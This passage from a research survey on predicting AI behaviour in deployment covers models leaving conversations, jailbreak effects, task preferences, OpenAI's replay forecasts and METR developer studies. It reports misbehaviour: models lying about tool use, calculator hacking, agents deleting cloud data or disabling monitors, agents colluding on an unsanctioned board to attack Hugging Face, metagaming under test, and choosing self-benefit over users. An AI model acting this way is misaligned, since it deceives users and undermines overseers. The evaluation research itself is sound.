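This estimate is rough. The 22% comes from one model, one dataset and the exit question alone. The tool and the code word produce few false exits, so rates measured with them need little such correction. The factor of four is the largest increase the researchers saw, and it came from single messages, most of them harmful requests, rather than from long ordinary conversations. If the model with the 32% rate were unaffected by other models' replies, its corrected rate would be at least 25%.

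### Leaving and refusing

A model that refuses a request, by declining it or steering away from it, stays in the conversation, so the user can rephrase or ask for something else. Leaving ends the conversation, whether or not the model has answered the last request.

Models sometimes refuse a request without leaving the conversation, or leave without refusing. Ensign and colleagues wrote messages in which a user asked for help covering up a bomb in a crowded building. Models refused but stayed, apparently because they might still talk the user out of it. In the real conversations, models left without having refused in 0–13% of cases. Across models, the refusal rate on BailBench did not seem to predict the exit rate, although the statistical tests were inconclusive.

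The clearest separation between refusing and leaving came from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. The researchers placed a jailbreak and a compliant reply to it before each BailBench message and tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Several jailbreaks reduced refusals, but exits tended to increase. These models left without refusing in 0–2% of cases when there was no jailbreak and in up to 34% when there was one.

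With the jailbreak, the model refused less often but left more often, so counting only refusals could overstate its willingness to help. Free exit raised a similar doubt in dictator games about players who shared only when they had to play. But the result does not show what the model was avoiding. It may have been reacting to the jailbreak itself instead of the request that followed. Models also left some harmless role-play conversations, and Ensign and colleagues suspect that models associate role-play with jailbreaks.

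The 34% figure also has a statistical problem. A model that calls the tool or writes the code word may write nothing else, so its output may not show whether it would have refused. For those two exits, the researchers ran the model separately without an exit. For each message, they then multiplied the chance of leaving by the chance of not refusing. This product is correct only if leaving and refusing are independent across runs of the same message.

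Suppose a model refuses a request in half of its runs and leaves in half. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%. But the true rate of leaving without refusing is zero if the model leaves in exactly the runs in which it would have refused, and 50% if it leaves in exactly the other runs. The same unknown correlation accounts for the difference between 6 and 180 deletions in the example of the agent and the log.

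In three versions of Qwen3-8B that other people had edited internally to remove refusals, the change in exits also depended on how the researchers offered the exit. The rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31% with some kinds of exit, but exits fell in two of the three versions with the exit question.

### A conversation-ending feature in a product

Anthropic has given some of its models the ability to actually end a conversation. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes this feature, which the company added to its consumer chat apps in August 2025. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it had the option. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, and presented the feature mainly as an easy precaution in case they do.

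The company lets Claude end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks Claude to end it. Claude is not supposed to end a conversation if the user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Because of these rules, the product's exit rate and the rate at which Claude would leave if it were free to do so are poor measures of each other. The models that Ensign and colleagues tested could leave for any reason, including a preference for another conversation. Anthropic gave no exit rate in its announcement, but it called the cases extreme and said that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature.

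Even a rarely used exit can affect which situations occur. If Claude can end an abusive conversation that might otherwise run to a hundred messages, the user may start several shorter ones instead. A test that sends a hundred abusive messages regardless of what the model does would then measure a situation that the exit has made less common in actual use.

### Whether an unused exit changes what a model says

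Being able to leave could also affect how a model behaves in conversations where it stays. Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, compared 96 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a tool for ending the chat with 112 in which it had no such tool. The simulated users followed scripts of five to eight messages and did not back down. The scripts covered eight situations, from ordinary frustration to threats of despair. Another copy of the same model rated the transcripts from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as how firmly the assistant held its position and how much it tried to appease the user.

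Claude ended all 12 conversations in which the user asked it to, and 8 of the 16 in which the user kept pressing for harmful content. It stayed in all 8 conversations with a user in distress, as the rules required, and in all 16 with a user who insulted it.

The exit barely changed Claude's firmness, though Mehta had expected it to make Claude firmer. Appeasement rose by 0.47 points in the conversations with insults and by 0.44 in those with harmful requests. Across all eight situations, it rose by 0.07, which is compatible with no effect.

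The result for insults is the better test because Claude never left those conversations, so both groups reached the end of the script. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.92, so the effect could be almost zero. Nine ratings in eight situations also allow 72 comparisons, of which three or four would probably look significant by chance.

The system prompt in the conversations with the tool also had an extra paragraph about abuse, harmful requests and users at risk, which might have changed Claude's tone even if it had offered no exit. Mehta's study is a small test of one model by one independent author, and it leaves open whether an unused exit has any effect. But it gives some reason to doubt that an exit makes a model much firmer.

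### Which goals models pick

Agents increasingly choose what to do next as well as how to do it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of five models with those of 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Each of the six potions required either two or four ingredients in a fixed order that the player had to discover. After a short practice with assigned potions, players chose which potion to attempt in each of 144 rounds. They then took a surprise test in which they had to make each potion four times. Nobody had promised a reward for learning the recipes, so players were free to make the same easy potion in every round.

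Each model played 50 times. The table shows the averages, with Centaur being a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

| Player | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the last potion | Correct on chosen potions | Correct on assigned potions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
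| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 63% | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one easy recipe and kept using it. Their median test score was 17%, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. GPT-5 looks about four times as competent on the potions it chose as on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes, but it scored lower on the potions it chose than on the test because it had spent rounds on potions it could not yet make.

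Claude Sonnet 4.5 matches the human average for easy potions only because it picked them almost every time in most runs and almost never in others. In all 50 runs, the potion it picked most often was the first on the list, so the list order probably determined whether it worked on an easy potion or a hard one. Its choices are therefore weak evidence that it prefers easy goals, although Molinaro and colleagues classify it, along with GPT-5 and Qwen3, as favoring them.

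The differences from people persisted when the researchers asked models to act like human participants, replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, or used invented words. GPT-5 had little room to reason in the main experiment. When told to think step by step, it repeated its last potion even more often, in 98% of rounds. The conclusions also held when the newer GPT-5.4 played the same on-screen version as the people.

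If an agent with GPT-5's habits picked its own work, it would seldom face a hard task. A test that assigns hard tasks would then overstate how often the agent's users see the misbehavior that such tasks provoke, like the attacks on infrastructure in OpenAI's tests with the hardest hacking problems. However, the game is very different from such work, and an agent that has to finish a job cannot keep repeating the part it has already solved.

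Every player went through the phases in the same order, so the test scores also reflect what each player had learned by then. The gap between chosen and assigned potions therefore does not measure selection alone either.

### Preferences between tasks

Anthropic tests directly which tasks its models prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports two such tests. In the first, the company wrote groups of tasks that differed in one respect, such as difficulty or harmfulness, and measured how often the model preferred each task to a fixed set of others. In the second, the model chose between pairs of realistic tasks over 50 rounds. Anthropic used the results to give each of 3,640 tasks an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing task A over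 task B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 200 points means that the model picks A about 76% of the time.

Mythos 5.1 ranked sabotage, harassment and manipulation lowest, as all earlier Claude models had. It preferred tasks that involve invention or let it decide the outcome. It also had a stronger preference for high stakes than Mythos 5 or Opus 5, and its 20 favorite tasks included urgent personal requests and work with a deadline. Anthropic released a newer version in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports few surprises in the card's welfare assessment, which covers such preferences.

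If Mythos 5.1 chose its work from a queue, these preferences would lead it to take on a larger share of urgent, high-stakes tasks than a test with an even mix contains. Any misbehavior specific to those tasks would then be more common than in the test.

But a rating applies only to a choice between two tasks, and few users offer the model such a choice. Someone who wants help with sabotage asks for it, and the model can comply, refuse or perhaps leave. Estimating an entry rate from ratings would require knowing how often the model gets to choose and what the alternatives are.

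Mythos 5.1 also slightly preferred harder tasks, though not the very hardest, while GPT-5 and Qwen3 picked easy potions. Differences between the models may fully explain this. Alternatively, a model may prefer harder tasks when it reads a description of them, but not when it has just failed at them several times. In the potion game, players learned after each attempt whether it had worked.

A further test asked models to trade benefits to themselves, such as the ability to end conversations, against benefits to users. Mythos 5.1 chose its own benefit in 25% of the trades where doing so would have made it less helpful, and other Claude models did so in 14–41%. Mythos 5.1 almost never chose its own benefit when the other option would have prevented anything worse than a brief annoyance. These trades resemble the exit prices that students named in Stockholm, but the students knew that their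 answers might be carried out. At least one of the trades could not be carried out in a test, because it offered to prevent a cyberattack that would seriously harm thousands of people.

### Experiments that are missing

No published experiment appears to give language models the dictator game with an exit, or to randomly assign a model either to face a scenario or to choose whether to enter it. Ensign and colleagues knew of no earlier academic work that studied exits for models in detail, and Molinaro and colleagues observe that most tests of language models set the goal in advance.

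Mehta's study comes closest, because it ran the same scripts with and without an exit. But the exit became available only after the conversation had begun, the main outcome was the model's tone, and the group without an exit included extra conversations from earlier pilot runs. In Ensign and colleagues' study, leaving had no consequences. The potion game had both assigned and chosen goals, but always in the same order.

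An exact copy of the dictator game might not be very informative. A model has no use for $10, and its training data probably includes the experiments on people, so it could reproduce their published results without any inclination of its own to give or leave. A scenario like the log of mistakes would be more useful, with one version in which the model has to take part and one in which it can opt out.

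### Whether a prompted choice predicts choice in deployment

The available evidence suggests that prompted choices give some indication of the direction of a model's preferences but little indication of how often it will act on them. The rates vary widely even between tests. Ensign and colleagues found that which messages led a model to leave depended on whether it could do so by using a tool, writing a code word or answering a question. On 59 neutral messages, one small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, left 59% of the time when leaving was the first option in the exit question and 11% when continuing was first. Because the rate changes this much with the order of two options, it cannot reliably predict how often the model would leave in a product where it is never asked.

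Models' stated preferences also differ from their behavior. In Anthropic's interviews, Mythos 5.1 said it wished it could end interactions with abusive users, yet Sonnet 4.6 had that ability in Mehta's experiment and never used it in response to insults. These are different models, but Mehta points to a similar tension within a single model. Mythos Preview asked for a way to exit some interactions, but when Anthropic asked it directly about abusive users, it mostly preferred to stay and try to help them.

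Models may also choose differently when they recognize a test, and a sudden well-being check or a list of paired tasks is easy to recognize. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far. The company also says it cannot yet separate the effect of test awareness on its welfare results from the effect of the model's character or tone.

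The aversion to harm is more consistent. Claude models rank harmful tasks last, Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations in simulations, and Sonnet 4.6 left half of the conversations in which a user kept pressing for harmful content. Rewording the exit offer also had more effect on how often models left than on which kinds of conversation they left. Similarly, the Zurich students' laboratory donations indicated which students were more generous but greatly overstated how much they gave elsewhere.

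A company with a conversation-ending feature could test the prediction directly by asking a model the exit question on a sample of its real conversations and comparing the answers with the conversations the model actually ended. Even a good match would apply only to an exit the company provided, and agents can also find options that nobody offered them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) summarizes an investigation in which the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board during a hacking evaluation and that about 700 had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. A test that began with every agent already taking part could not have measured whether agents would join, which was the behavior of interest.

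## Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI forecasts how often an unreleased model will misbehave by replaying a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with it and examining its new replies. Marcus Williams and colleagues at the company call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. ChatGPT's logs contain situations that users and earlier models produced, in the proportions in which they arose. The researchers also measured the real rates of misbehavior after release, so their study shows how far off the forecasts are when the situations come from an older model's users.

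### How a replay works

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and a model already in service. They pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off right after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply in each of these shortened conversations, called prefixes.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. The researchers write a grading prompt for each kind they decide to track, then leave the prompt unchanged. A grader model applies the prompt to the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast rate. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

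In the formula for the deployed rate, a replay takes the entry rates from the old model's deployment and measures the new model's conditional rates. Evaluators don't have to estimate how often users push back or ask about relationships, because a random sample contains these conversations in their usual proportions.

A replay can also reduce the error from treating assigned and chosen cases alike. A chat model's next reply depends on the conversation so far, the tools and information the software supplies, and chance. If the replay reproduces all of that, the new reply is a fair sample of what the model would have written at that point. When a reply involves several steps, such as a series of searches, the model chooses the steps itself. The coding agent in the invented example would start from the user's request and open the folder with the log only if it chose to.

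Each replay covers a single reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns of conversation did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### The data and the competing forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing a tool's results, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and writing in the reasoning that the model was being tested.

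The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts are the main ones, and they were blind but registered after the release.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One assumes that each behavior will be as common with the new model as with the last one. The other uses OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts, which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers converted the test scores into rates by fitting a line to the scores and real rates of earlier models. The tests cover only nine of the behaviors, all involving restricted content.

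### Predicting the direction of change

For those nine behaviors, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviors, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed that test, so it could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without those three cases, predictions from the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10. When the rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than chance. Predictions from replay were right in 8 of 14 cases, and those from the difficult prompts in 9.

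Replay can correctly predict whether a behavior will become more or less common even when its estimated rate is wrong. The researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new models, so any bias that affects both equally cancels out. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, simulated harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4.

### Predicting the rate

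The researchers usually measured errors as ratios, so if the real rate is 20, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both twofold errors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, though the largest errors were roughly ten times as large. Across all three releases, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others, and even a method that only separated common behaviors from rare ones would have a high correlation.

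The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
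| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replaying conversations correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

The main preregistered test asked whether replay was more accurate than assuming no change. It used this score for each behavior, where p is the forecast, N is the number of real replies in the sample and K is the number the grader flagged:

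score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, because it means the forecast made the actual count less surprising. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average, so the test did not support the claim that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). The score gives most weight to common behaviors, and an equally large loss on fabricated facts offset replay's large gain on lying about tools.

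Replay did better than the difficult prompts, with a lower score on 6 of 9 behaviors (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the original pre-release forecasts, replay had no statistically significant advantage over either method.

Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which makes it hard to improve on a prediction of no change. Replay was closer than that prediction for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the other 9. But looking only at large changes favors replay, because a prediction of no change is then always wrong by at least 1.5-fold. A developer also cannot know before release which behaviors will change that much.

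Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's real rate, and in five of those cases the rate then moved in the forecast direction. In the other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking became more common although the forecasts implied a fall. Comparing two simulated rates, as the researchers did for direction, is safer than comparing a simulated rate with a real one.

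Replay can also reveal behaviors that nobody had thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before that release. A single, fairly common behavior, found in retrospect, is weak evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because people used GPT-5.4 for different things than GPT-5.2, or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions in which GPT-5.4 worked. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. Let r(old) be GPT-5.4's simulated rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations, r(own) its simulated rate on prefixes from its own conversations, and R its real rate. Then:

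r(old) / R = [r(old) / r(own)] × [r(own) / R]

The ratio r(old) / R is the full forecast error. r(old) and r(own) share the same model and simulated environment and differ only in the source of the prefixes, so r(old) / r(own) is the prefix error. r(own) and R share the same model and source of conversations, so r(own) / R is the environment error. This is the ratio version of the earlier division of forecast error into wrong weights and wrong conditional rates.

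As in that division, the two errors can cancel, so the separate comparisons are more informative than the accuracy of the forecast.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for any behavior would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off 21-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error (21 / 2.5 = 8.4). The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from what serves real users, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return different results a month later.

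This result helps assess whether selection makes forecasts unreliable. The conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 could differ in who was writing, what they asked for and how the model's earlier replies had shaped the discussion, yet replacing one set with the other changed no behavior's simulated rate by more than about 2.5-fold. An error of that size can still matter, because a developer might prepare for 40 incidents and have 100, but it is far smaller than the 30-fold range in the invented example of the agent and the log.

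The 2.5-fold figure may be too low for behaviors that depend on tools, because both rates in the prefix comparison were measured in the imperfect simulation. If GPT-5.4 rarely had a reason to misuse the simulated browser, it would rarely do so whichever conversations the researchers used. The comparison would then show little about how much the choice of conversations mattered with a real browser.

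### Similar models and models with new abilities

The small prefix error is good evidence about successive models that resemble each other. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 belong to the same series and ran in the same product a few months apart, so most people probably asked them much the same questions.

Traffic also changes while a model stays the same. In the earlier deployments, a behavior's rate typically varied more within one deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. OpenAI updated its system prompts during these periods, so the variation within a deployment may not be due only to changes in what users asked. The researchers conclude that prefixes from the most recent weeks would probably give better forecasts than prefixes from the longer periods they used. When OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-5.5, it used recent GPT-5.4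 conversations and still warned that both the traffic and its own processing drift over time.

The evidence is weaker for slow changes in users' habits, because the real rates for GPT-5.4 came from the second and third weeks after release. Users of Claude Code left the agent unsupervised much more often after hundreds of sessions than at first, and such a change could take more than three weeks to appear.

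The study offers little reassurance about a model with new abilities, and Williams and colleagues themselves warn against applying their results to such cases. People who learn that a model can manage their email will start asking it to, but the old conversations contain few prefixes of that kind. Ordinary ChatGPT logs contain no cases of an always-on agent coming across a malicious message without having received any request. Reweighting the old conversations would not help, because they include no examples of that situation to give more weight to.

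OpenAI had this kind of problem with a model built to work for long periods. After several incidents, it paused the model's internal deployment and wrote new tests based on the failures it had observed. It concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it matches both the mix and the length of real trajectories. Replaying an earlier model's short tasks would not have met that standard.

### Replaying agents without letting them act

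Agents make the environment harder to reproduce. A single coding task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, and those files may since have been changed or deleted. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The imitating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them. When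 the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic in this way, the rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones.

The simulation is least reliable when a new model seeks out situations that its predecessor didn't, because the original run helps least when the new model acts differently. If the old model never opened a folder, for example, its run contains no record of the contents. The copy of the code may include that folder, but the imitating model may have to make up the contents of a file on another system.

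The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a later comparison of this kind. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 Codex tasks and counted serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73. Unlike in the test where each run begins at a barrier, each model took its own steps from the user's last message, so the counts depend on how often it got into difficult situations as well as what it did next. They don't reflect any difference in the tasks that people would bring to each model.

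### Whether models recognize a replay

Replay could also help with evaluation awareness, since its prompts come from real users. The researchers tested this on GPT-5.2's real conversations, its replayed conversations and its runs on six groups of traditional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each conversation or run and judged whether it was a test or ordinary use. Other monitors checked the model's written reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness, including metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

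| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests of alignment | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classes the run as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The traditional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

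The match between real and replayed conversations is encouraging, but it comes from the easiest case. GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own traffic, whereas in a forecast a new model continues conversations that users had with an older model. Everything before the final reply was real, so the copies of GPT-5.2 had little simulated text to judge.

Later results with simulated tools were more mixed. On Codex tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of that gap may not reflect flaws in the simulation, because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, it chose Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, which suggests that small differences remained. Astra still had a lower rate of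 serious misbehavior than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed awareness. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it noticed the test, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay measures what a new model does next in an old conversation, but not where its own replies would have taken the conversation. Suppose a new model offers to sort the user's email in 1% of conversations, half of those users accept, and the model then deletes something important in 20% of those cases. That would be 100 incidents per 100,000 conversations, a higher rate than for most of the behaviors in the study. If the old model never made the offer, no prefix contains a user who accepted it, and a replay of single replies would record none of the deletions. The early experiments with several turns found no such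 problem in ordinary chat, but that does not rule it out for agents that run for hours.

The study covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main analysis also excluded business accounts, Codex, companies that use the models through the API, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which do not appear in a user's history. People may choose a temporary chat for subjects they want to keep private, and the model may behave differently on those subjects. The comparison after release could not reveal any such difference because it excluded the same traffic.

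Grading errors can also go unnoticed if they affect both the forecast and the check after release. If a grader misses half the lies in the replay and half the lies after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high as predicted. Several of the behaviors are hard to detect without evidence of intent in the model's written reasoning. A future model whose written reasoning contains less of this evidence could appear to improve in both the forecast and the check.

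The method still has trouble with rare events. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. If the replay finds no failures, the rule used for the sabotage tests puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 per million, or 3,000 cases in a billion conversations. The researchers suggest stratified sampling, which draws more of the risky conversations and then corrects for the oversampling. OpenAI also continues to use adversarial tests for severe but rare failures.

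### Public conversations as a substitute

Only a developer can replay its own traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Ensign and colleagues used the same collection to study exits.

WildChat's users agreed to have their chats published, so the collection has both kinds of selection that economists distinguish in experiments. People willing to publish their chats may differ from other users, and they may avoid sensitive subjects because they know the chats will be public. The conversations are also short. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

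For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found a mean forecast error of 2.44-fold with 100,000 WildChat conversations and 1.75-fold with recent private traffic. WildChat still predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behavior 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference in accuracy can't be attributed to the use of volunteers alone, because WildChat is also older than the private data and comes from a simpler product.

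Outside researchers usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which makes some kinds of deception harder to grade. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the mean error for misaligned behavior from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tools were a much greater problem. In a related analysis that included two more models, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents as for the others. WildChat's short chats give a model few chances to misreport a long task or misuse a tool.

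WildChat also allows comparisons between companies that cannot share their private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of its prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for severe misbehavior in invented conversations. The two sets of scores ranked these eleven models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

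The two methods' rankings may agree because a model's behavior in ordinary chats indicates how it behaves when the stakes are high. Or they may agree because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, that also appear in ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. Newer models also tended to score better on both measures, so the rankings could agree even if the two methods were measuring different things.

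## Selection by users and by routing software

A replay preserves the choices that users and routers made, but it does not show which tasks people would have kept out of a test. METR has direct evidence of such choices from two experiments with programmers. The experiments measured how AI tools affect the speed of work, not how models behave, but the programmers chose which tasks to submit, and METR asked them what they had left out.

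### Tasks that developers kept out of a study

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI tools. The researchers measured the change in working time as

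S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A value of −50% would mean AI halves the time. Across 246 tasks, S was +19%, so developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before the study, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Developers listed their tasks before each was randomly assigned to a group, so they could not steer easy tasks toward one group. The comparison is therefore fair for the listed tasks, but it provides no evidence about tasks they didn't list. Becker and colleagues classed an unrepresentative choice of tasks as a factor with an unclear effect on the result. Developers described the tasks they submitted as standard work, though on the short side, and the instructions had asked for tasks of two hours at most.

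The problem was much larger in the follow-up, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

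Both intervals from the follow-up include zero, so the results are compatible with no speed-up. METR still thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, because developers described avoiding work without AI. Each task they submitted had a one in two chance of having to be done without AI, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other developers declined to join the study, or left it, because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

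Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on five of them and by 60% on the other five, which reduces the total from 20 hours to 13, or by 35%. If the developer withholds four of the tasks with the 60% cut, AI reduces the time for the remaining six from 12 hours to 9.8, or by 18%.

METR's argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. The first study gives some reason to doubt this, since developers expected a speed-up and got a slowdown, but people can be wrong about the average and still rank their tasks correctly. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the follow-up data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. This suggests that their expectations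 were somewhat informative, but the evidence is weak because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly to get a large difference and did not calculate margins of error.

TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing data, which raised the overall speed-up from 6% to 20%. The adjustment assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, and that the missing developers resemble the developer in the sample with the largest estimated speed-up, 25%. METR's survey gives the share of developers who withheld some tasks, but not the share of tasks they withheld, and METR believes only a minority of tasks and developers are missing. TFD presents the 20% as an illustration, not a best guess.

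METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the studies. A developer who dislikes working without AI has less reason to put up with it for $50, so the lower rate could have increased withholding even if the tools had not improved. METR concludes from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. But the pay and the tools changed together, so the data cannot separate their effects.

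Some developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip. They were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Withholding tasks beforehand narrows the range of work studied but keeps the comparison fair, whereas abandoning them afterward may leave the two groups of tasks no longer alike. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists attrition among the threats to internal validity, meaning whether a study has correctly identified a cause. If developers abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the study will underestimate how long work takes without AI, and so underestimate the benefit of AI.

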